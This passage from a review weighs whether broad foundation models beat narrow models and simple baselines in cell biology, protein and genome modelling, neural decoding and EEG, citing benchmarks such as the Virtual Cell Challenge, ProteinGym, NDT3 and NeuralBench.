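Deep models still do not clearly beat simple ones under better scoring methods. Mao and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the score, and that simple baselines remained competitive on several scores. *The Delta Gap* (2026) scores only the changes in activity, so models get no credit for predicting a cell's normal state. The predictions of its three deep variants had correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.21 with the real changes, and a trivial linear model beat all three. *Representation learning of single-cell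 RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out" and notes that some recent tests do favour foundation models.

Newer models have made some progress. *PerturbDiff* (2026) introduces a model that, when trained from scratch on experiments that changed cells, outperformed its rivals on nearly all of 12 measures on two large datasets and came second on a smaller one. Pretraining on other cells improved it further, so the results are evidence that broad pretraining helps, but also that a model can do well without it.

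*OCCAM* (2026) tests another new model, Occam, on three types of cell with four measures each. Occam came first in eight of the 12 comparisons among trained models, but in only five once simple baselines were included. On one type of stem cell, each of the five deep models had an average error 10 to 15 times that of a baseline that predicted the average untreated cell.

### What won the Virtual Cell Challenge

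The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest in this kind of prediction. In 2025 it gave teams the effects of some gene changes in human embryonic stem cells and asked them to predict the effects of others in the same cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. In its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the institute reported that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all measures. The winning team combined a pretrained cell model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training experiments.

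The 2026 contest was a harder test of breadth. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of gene changes in cell types for which they had only untreated examples. They could train on any other data.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that the leading teams took much the same approach, looking up how other cells had responded to the same gene change and adjusting that response to suit the new cells. They could do this because public data already covered changes to 277 of the 300 test genes in the leukaemia cells and 298 in two other cell types. The task was therefore mostly recombination, with a familiar gene change in an unfamiliar cell.

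Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with 0.44 points. Its data came from experiments on more than 200 disease-related cell types. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33. They used no pretrained foundation model, but had cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The third-placed team used a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but corrected its output with measured responses.

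Broad training data does seem to have helped here, but the data covered a wide range of experiments on cells rather than a wide range of undisturbed cells. We can't tell from the contest how much of Illumina's lead came from its data, because the teams' methods also differed.

Even the ten leading models in the validation round transferred too much from one type of cell to another and missed much of what makes each type different. When scientists change the same gene in two types of cell, the measured responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the models predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89.

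Other tests suggest that success depends on having similar cases in the training data. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of STATE, the Arc Institute's own model, fell steadily as the true response became less like the nearest response in its training data. Mao and colleagues found the same with new pairs of genes. For the genes that responded most strongly, predictions had the wrong direction 36% of the time when neither gene in the pair had been changed in training, 29% when one had, and 23% when both had. Success therefore came mostly from coverage in the training data, and partly from recombining what was learned there.

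### How a protein language model judges a mutation

Developers train protein language models much as they train text models, using sequences from public databases without labels for what each protein does. *VenusMutHub* (2025) describes the main types. The ESM models learn to fill in hidden amino acids, while others, such as ProGen2, learn to predict the next one.

Such a model can still judge mutations, because evolution tends to remove harmful ones. An amino acid that rarely appears in a certain setting is probably bad for the protein. A common score for a single mutation is

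score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

where both probabilities depend on the rest of the chain. Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the new one 2%. The score is ln(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3.0, so the model expects the mutation to do harm.

The usual test is ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory experiments covering millions of mutated proteins. For each experiment, researchers use Spearman correlation to compare the model's ranking of the mutations with the measured ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

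Adding more sequences has not steadily improved protein language models. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compares 14 models with the same training scheme, each trained on a different year's version of a large protein database, from 2011 to 2024. Their ProteinGym scores rose and fell from year to year. The database's size and variety grew together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but neither produced a reliable gain.

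The evidence on model size is more favourable. *ProtLingo* (2026) tested several protein models under the same conditions on ProteinGym and another benchmark, and larger models generally scored best. However, the benefit seems to shrink as models grow. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) measured how well each layer of the ESM2 models predicts mutations. In models with 650 million parameters or more, the middle layers already did well and the last layers added little.

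### AlphaFold and built-in structure

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, the most famous success in this field, for a single task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned mainly from shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment. Drug Target Review nonetheless lists it alongside large language models as a successful foundation model.

AlphaFold 2, the breakthrough version from 2020, has several facts about proteins built into its design. It receives the target sequence together with related sequences from other species, lined up position by position. Positions that tend to change together across species are often in contact in the folded protein. The network keeps a record for every pair of positions and updates these records in groups of three, because the distances between three points limit one another. The part that places the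 atoms also treats a protein as the same object however it is rotated.

A general model would have to learn all this from examples. AlphaFold's success is therefore good evidence that a narrow model with the right inductive bias can solve a very hard problem without any training on text, pictures or other biological tasks. It doesn't show that broader training would have failed, because that would require comparing models trained on narrower and broader data. AlphaFold also benefits from broad data, since the related sequences it receives come from databases covering many thousands of species.

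*ProTEUS* (2026) measures more directly how much built-in structure can add to a protein model. Its model was trained on the measured effects of mutations and has a component that focuses it on the mutated positions. An otherwise matched model without this component had a Spearman correlation of 0.606, compared with 0.840 for the full model.

### Evo2 and AlphaGenome

Evo2, the next-letter predictor that Breslow and colleagues tested on in-context learning, is one of the broadest models in biology. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* reports that it has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on data from more than 128,000 genomes. These genomes covered all the main branches of life. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* notes that the model can take in up to a million letters at once.

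AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, also reads a million letters of DNA, but it learned from measurements of what DNA does. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) trained it on human and mouse data to predict thousands of these measurements along the sequence. The human data include 5,930 sets of measurements of 11 kinds, including how active genes are, where proteins attach to DNA, and how cells cut and join RNA (splicing).

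Both models can estimate the effect of a variant, which is a difference in DNA between people. This is especially useful in the roughly 98% of human DNA that doesn't code for proteins, where a variant's effect is hard to guess. Evo2 can compare the probability of the two versions of the sequence:

score = ln p(variant sequence) − ln p(ordinary sequence)

AlphaGenome instead predicts each measurement for both versions and takes the difference:

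changeₖ = fₖ(variant sequence) − fₖ(ordinary sequence)

where k is one of the measurements, such as the activity of a certain gene in a certain tissue.

The first gives a single number, which may show that a variant is unusual and perhaps harmful, but not what it does or where. The second can suggest a mechanism. For example, *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* used AlphaGenome to estimate how five variants linked to that disease, a form of spinal arthritis, affect gene activity and splicing. However, *AlphaGenome*, a separate article on the model, reports that it still has trouble predicting splicing that differs between tissues.

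AlphaGenome's training is therefore better suited to explaining a human variant. Determining which model is more accurate at picking out harmful variants would require scoring the same variants with both. Even if AlphaGenome were more accurate, that would not be clear evidence for narrow training data, because it covers only two species instead of many thousands but learned 11 kinds of measurement together.

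Evo2's breadth allows it to work on species for which nobody has made such measurements. It can also generate DNA, which AlphaGenome was not built to do. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used an earlier version, Evo, trained on the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms. In these organisms, genes with related functions often sit next to each other, so Evo could use the DNA around a gene of a certain type to write a new gene with a similar function. This resembles completing a text from its context, and it depends on training on many examples of how genes are arranged.

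### Noise and differences between laboratories

One explanation for the weak gains in cell models is poor data. Sequencing misses many RNA copies, so an active gene can look silent. Laboratories also use different methods, so a model trained on many studies may learn the differences between laboratories instead of biology.

Mao and colleagues tested this by training six models on four datasets and using them to predict the results of another study, all with the same leukaemia cells. When the training data were simply pooled, the models predicted the right direction of change 57.4% of the time. Adjusting the training data first, so that untreated cells from different studies looked alike, raised this to between 61.4% and 63.0%. Differences between laboratories therefore explain part of the problem, but most of it remained after the adjustment, since guessing would be right half the time.

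Adding one dataset to the training mixture improved all six measures on average, but adding another from the same earlier study made all six worse. Combining more sources therefore does not guarantee better results. Robot researchers found the same when they pooled recordings from different machines.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results of protein and DNA models. The scores of protein models also stopped rising steadily, even though reading a sequence is far more reliable than counting RNA in a single cell.

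### Many sequences, few surprises

Sequences also add less variety than their number suggests, because they are related by descent. A protein found in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas may be almost identical in all three. Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related measurements is worth when estimating an average:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of measurements, r is the average correlation between them, and n_eff is the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative. If r is 0.1, a thousand measurements and a million measurements are each about as informative as ten independent ones. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only an analogy for training a neural network, but it shows how a database can grow enormously without becoming much more informative.

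Many developers try to reduce this problem by training on versions of the protein databases that group similar sequences together, such as UniRef50, which groups sequences that are at least 50% identical. The models trained on yearly data used UniRef100, which merges only identical sequences and fragments, so many of the later additions were probably close relatives of proteins already included.

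The best support for broad training data comes from the comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which DNA from many species was more useful than a much larger amount of human DNA. Human genomes are nearly identical, so adding more of them helps little. Collections of cells could have a similar problem, since ten thousand liver cells from one donor are mostly repeats.

Related sequences are still useful. AlphaFold depends on them because the small differences between relatives show which positions change together. Researchers could test directly whether relatedness caused the plateau in protein models by training them on equally large datasets that differ only in how closely related their sequences are.

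### Learning something other than what the test asks

The training objective probably best explains the weak results in cells. A model can fill in a missing gene by learning which genes are usually active together, without learning which genes control which. The activity of genes A and B may rise and fall together because A activates B, because B activates A, or because a third gene activates both. Switching off A would reduce B's activity only in the first case, but undisturbed cells can look the same in all three.

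As this predicts, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on undisturbed cells helped a little and training on experiments helped more. The same idea would also explain why Geneformer could get better at filling in blanks without getting consistently better at other tasks.

Protein models have a milder version of the same problem. Evolution keeps proteins that help an organism survive, while a laboratory may measure how tightly a protein binds to one molecule or how much heat it can stand. A model that learned perfectly which sequences are common in nature could still be wrong about which mutations improve these properties. More data seems to keep helping when a model is trained and tested on the same thing. *ProTEUS* trained on mutations whose effects had been measured, and scores were still improving at the largest amount of data tried, although the gains were getting smaller.

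Training on the right kind of measurement doesn't guarantee success either. Illumina had a vast collection of gene-changing experiments, but in the validation round of the 2026 contest its model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly. DeepTech深科技 reported that the usual number in the real experiments was between 22 and 44.

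## Brain recordings: models trained across animals and people

Brain recordings from mammals are hard to pool into one large training set because nobody can identify which neuron in one monkey's brain corresponds to a given neuron in another's. Biologists can at least line up gene measurements from different laboratories, because genes have the same names in every cell.

### What the recordings measure

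The most detailed recordings follow single neurons. Researchers either implant electrodes, which pick up brief electrical pulses called spikes, or use a microscope to watch a fluorescent protein light up in active neurons. Both methods capture a small fraction of a mammal's neurons, and a different set in each animal.

Two other methods need no surgery but show brain activity in less detail. In electroencephalography (EEG), each electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain. Each block averages over tens of thousands of neurons, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, and many different models explain the scans equally well.

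In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) use an example of two noisy neurons to show why it is hard to match recordings from different brains. One neuron fires when the animal moves left and the other when it moves right. No amount of data from other animals can reveal which neuron is which in a new animal, so researchers have to record the new animal moving in both directions. EEG electrodes sit in roughly standard places, which makes recordings easier to match, but the recordings still differ between people, machines, electrode layouts and tasks.

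### Two proposals

Wang and Chen (2023) argued in *Large-scale Foundation Models and Generative AI for BigData Neuroscience* that foundation models would open many new directions in brain research. Researchers have since made two more specific proposals.

Mineault and colleagues' roadmap proposes models that predict a brain's next state from its past activity, much as a language model predicts the next word. Combined with a simulated body and environment, such a model could become a working imitation of an animal or person. They reason that people cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate, so brain data might steer AI towards designs with the same strengths. They acknowledge that people also fight wars and have biases, and that the safety benefit rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate.

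*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes adding human brain data to the training of general-purpose models. Speech, writing and other observable actions come from brain activity but leave out most of it. The hope is that the available brain recordings contain useful information missing from those actions, such as why a person chose a particular word. Because brain scans are scarce and expensive, the paper suggests reserving them for a few valuable steps, such as those that now use people's ratings of answers or examples of human reasoning.

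Brain activity, B(t), almost certainly contains more information than a person writes down. It is less certain that a recording, B\*(t), keeps that extra information, because recordings are blurred and noisy and may lose exactly what text lacks.

### A shared model of the mouse visual cortex

The best evidence for pooling recordings comes from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). Wang, Fahey and colleagues showed natural videos to mice and trained a network to predict how each neuron in the visual cortex would respond.

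The network has four parts. One works out what the mouse sees, given the position of its eyes, and another tracks its running speed and pupil size. A large "core" turns this information into 512 visual features at each location. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity:

r = exp(h · w + b)

Here h is the list of features at the neuron's preferred location, w is the neuron's own list of 512 weights, and b is a constant. The readout accounts for differences between neurons, so the core can be the same for every mouse.

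Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core and fitted the other three parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video per mouse. For comparison, they trained all four parts from scratch on each new mouse.

A model's score is the correlation between its predicted responses and the actual ones, divided by the highest correlation that the neuron's noise would allow. If a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.8 and the tested model reaches 0.52, the score is 0.65.

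| Test | Trained on one mouse | With the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Video needed to exceed 0.65 on new natural videos | Over 60 minutes | Under 30 minutes |
| Video needed to exceed 0.55 on drifting striped patches | Over 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Scores for another mouse, with 33 to 53 minutes per recording | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

The shared core improved predictions for all five kinds of stimulus absent from training: the striped patches, still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. The models also reproduced properties of individual neurons. For the 11% of neurons that responded most selectively to the angle of a pattern, the models' estimates of the preferred angle were typically within 4 degrees of the measured angle.

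This is a success on new animals and new stimuli, but it supports the weak claim about breadth more than the strong one. Models trained on a single mouse could also predict responses to striped patches once they had over an hour of video, so the shared core mainly reduced the amount of recording needed.

The comparison also doesn't separate the number of mice from the amount of data, since the shared core was trained on at least 12 times as much video as any single-mouse model. The mouse in the last row of the table has 14 recordings averaging 42 minutes, or nearly ten hours in total. To separate the two effects, the researchers could compare a core trained on that mouse alone with one trained on ten hours of similar recordings from eight mice.

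Mineault and colleagues offer a formula that helps explain why pooling works here. They simulated neurons and fitted the results to

FEVE = R²core × σ(a log t + b log R²core + c)

FEVE is the share of a neuron's predictable variation that the model explains, t is the recording time for that neuron, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. R²core is the highest FEVE the core can reach. If it is 0.6, no amount of recording in the new animal will raise FEVE above 0.6.

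They then applied the same approach to earlier data from mice. The readout improved quickly with more recording (a slope of 1.13), while the core improved slowly (0.15). The core therefore needs far more data, but researchers can collect it from many animals because each new mouse's recordings help train the same core.

### Movement: when other animals' data stops helping

The mouse model takes video as input, in the same format for every mouse, so it never has to match one animal's neurons with another's. A decoder, which works out an intended movement from neural activity, does have to handle this mismatch because its inputs come from different neurons in each subject. The mismatch is similar to the one between different robots.

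Ye and colleagues built a large decoder called NDT3, which could eventually help paralysed people control a cursor or a robotic arm. They trained it on about 2,000 hours of spikes and movements from more than 30 monkeys and humans. According to a poster on the model, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, six of them were human.

In one experiment, every model received 1.5 hours of recordings from the sessions used in the test, most of them from one monkey. Adding 200 hours from that monkey improved the predictions slightly, while adding 200 hours from ten or more other monkeys did not improve them. This is a fairer test of breadth than most because the amount of added data was the same. The narrow data helped more, but it did so because it covered the monkey used in the test.

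NDT3 was more useful when the researchers had little data for the task. They fine-tuned it on eight datasets, four from monkeys and four from humans. The largest model, with 350 million parameters and all 2,000 hours of training data, had the best average score. But it was not significantly better than a model of the same size trained on 200 hours, and a 45-million-parameter model gained nothing on average from the increase to 2,000 hours. Apparently, the 2,000-hour models had also trained on other recordings of some of the people in the tests, while the 200-hour models had not.

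Pretraining's advantage over training from scratch disappeared once a task had about 1.5 hours of its own data, which researchers can collect in a few sessions. More data from the task still improved the results after that point, so the recordings still contained useful information.

Part of the problem may lie in the design of NDT3, which processes recording channels in groups of 32. Shuffling the channels in the test session made earlier recordings of the same monkey no more useful than recordings of a different monkey, and so did shifting them by just 16 places. The model had learned what each input position meant and could not adapt to the new arrangement with one minute of data.

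Another experiment tested whether pretraining had taught NDT3 how the brain represents direction. A monkey pushed in eight directions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on only three of them. For the other five, NDT3 mostly predicted movements in those three directions. A simple linear method, applied to a two-dimensional summary of the same neural activity, got the new directions roughly right. The neural activity therefore contained information about the new directions, which a method with a suitable inductive bias could extract.

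Pretraining did help in some unfamiliar conditions, such as a changed arm posture, and even in brain areas that control eye movements. Ye and colleagues caution that the model may have learned features that many experiments share, such as the timing of trials, instead of anything about the brain. They also leave open whether the limit comes from the data or their methods, but they conclude in the abstract that enlarging this type of model "seems unlikely to resolve" the differences between recordings and the repetitiveness of the recorded movements.

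Movement recordings, which are cheaper than brain recordings, may help with the repetitiveness. *NeuroPB* (2026) and *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (2026) both describe decoders that first learn from movement recordings alone. In the second paper, this approach matched two existing types of decoder while using about a third as much neural data.

### Scalp recordings: large models against small ones

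EEG is easier to collect, so researchers can test broad models on many more people and tasks. The results of two large comparisons from 2026 seem to conflict.

*NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) compared six foundation models with eight small networks trained from scratch. The 36 tasks ranged from detecting seizures to identifying which picture a person was looking at. The foundation models REVE, LaBraM and LUNA ranked highest, but only by a small margin. When the researchers added more datasets for some tasks, CTNet, which has 150,000 parameters compared with REVE's 69 million, moved into third place.

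In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 30 foundation models and 25 narrower ones on 57 tasks, and found that foundation models did better on most of them. The two results are compatible, because a model can do better on most tasks by only a small margin. Banville and colleagues also used one training recipe for every model, which may have held back foundation models that need a different one.

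Careful tuning of the small networks also matters, as Xu and colleagues found in other fields. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) reports that tuning often improved these networks substantially. The best foundation models still clearly outperformed them on two large clinical datasets, but the small networks did as well or better on small datasets. These results are more even than those in cell biology, where simple arithmetic often beat foundation models.

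Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of pretraining by training ten models with and without it. Pretraining raised the average score by 0.4 points when the models had 2% of the labelled data for each task, and by 8.2 points when they had all of it. This is the reverse of the pattern in NDT3, and it counts against Banville and colleagues' suggestion that small networks catch up when labelled data is plentiful. One possible reason is that a pretrained EEG model needs a fair number of examples before it can apply what it has learned to a new task.

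The most useful experiment for judging whether models need more data comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained REVE on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG while keeping its design fixed. The extra data raised average scores by 6.7 points on people whose data was also in the fine-tuning set, and by 4.2 points on new people. Larger models were not consistently better. The larger collections presumably included more people and more kinds of recording, so the gain could have come from either quantity or breadth.

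Models still have difficulty with people who were not in their training data. Banville and colleagues tested models on such people and found that, on several standard tasks, such as telling which movement a person is imagining, scores were often close to those of a model that ignores the EEG.

### How much data is enough?

The datasets behind these results differ greatly in size and variety.

| Source | Subjects | Hours | What the subjects did |
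|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, shared core | 8 mice | Over 15 | Watched natural videos |
| Ye and colleagues, NDT3 | Over 30 monkeys and humans | About 2,000 | Mostly reached and grasped |
| Banville and colleagues, tests only | 9,478 people | 13,603 | 36 tasks, including sleep |

Recording enough data to model the visual cortex seems feasible. Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies and estimated how much recording a model would need to explain 80% of the predictable variation in neurons' responses. They estimated about 3 hours for the first visual area in macaques, 8 hours for the same area in mice, and 26 hours for a higher visual area in macaques. These are best-case figures because the test images were similar to the training images. Sharing a core across animals should reduce the recording time needed for each new animal.

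Nobody has a comparable estimate for a whole brain. Mineault and colleagues estimated that a mouse's brain might contain anywhere from about 10,000 to a million independent patterns of activity. They call for recordings of varied behaviour and rich stimuli, across the senses and movement. Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data, but ten datasets account for over 94% of the single-neuron data in one major archive, and most of those come from zebrafish and mice.

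A shortage of data is therefore a good explanation for the modest results in EEG, where scores were still rising at 30,000 hours, less than a twentieth of the audio used to train Whisper. It explains NDT3's results less well. NDT3 lacks a way to match neurons between subjects and was trained on few kinds of movement, so another thousand hours of monkeys reaching for targets would probably add little. Better methods and more varied behaviour look more promising.

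### Using brain data to train other models

None of these experiments tests the proposal to improve general-purpose AI with human brain data. The closest evidence comes from image recognition. Mineault and colleagues review studies in which researchers trained networks to classify pictures while making the networks' internal activity resemble activity in an animal's brain. In one study, data from 8,000 mouse neurons raised accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5%.

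But most of these studies compared the result with an ordinary network, not with one trained specifically to resist disturbances. Mineault and colleagues included this comparison in a simulation that used a robust artificial network in place of a brain. An ordinary network was right on 45% of signals altered to fool the classifier. Copying the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%, but training directly on altered signals raised it to 68%. Doing both added at most one more percentage point. In a similar simulation with photographs, the benefit of copying shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity.

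Noise and a shortage of relevant data are both serious problems for a proposal that depends on human brain scans. More than two-thirds of the hours in Banville and colleagues' collection come from two sleep datasets. The dataset for decoding sentences has 12 people and 21.5 hours, and the one for decoding videos has 20 people and 16.3 hours. REVE did better than the small networks on both tasks, which is encouraging for broad pretraining, but its scores were low. Researchers would need much more data of this kind to find out whether a language model can learn anything from brain activity that it can't learn from text.
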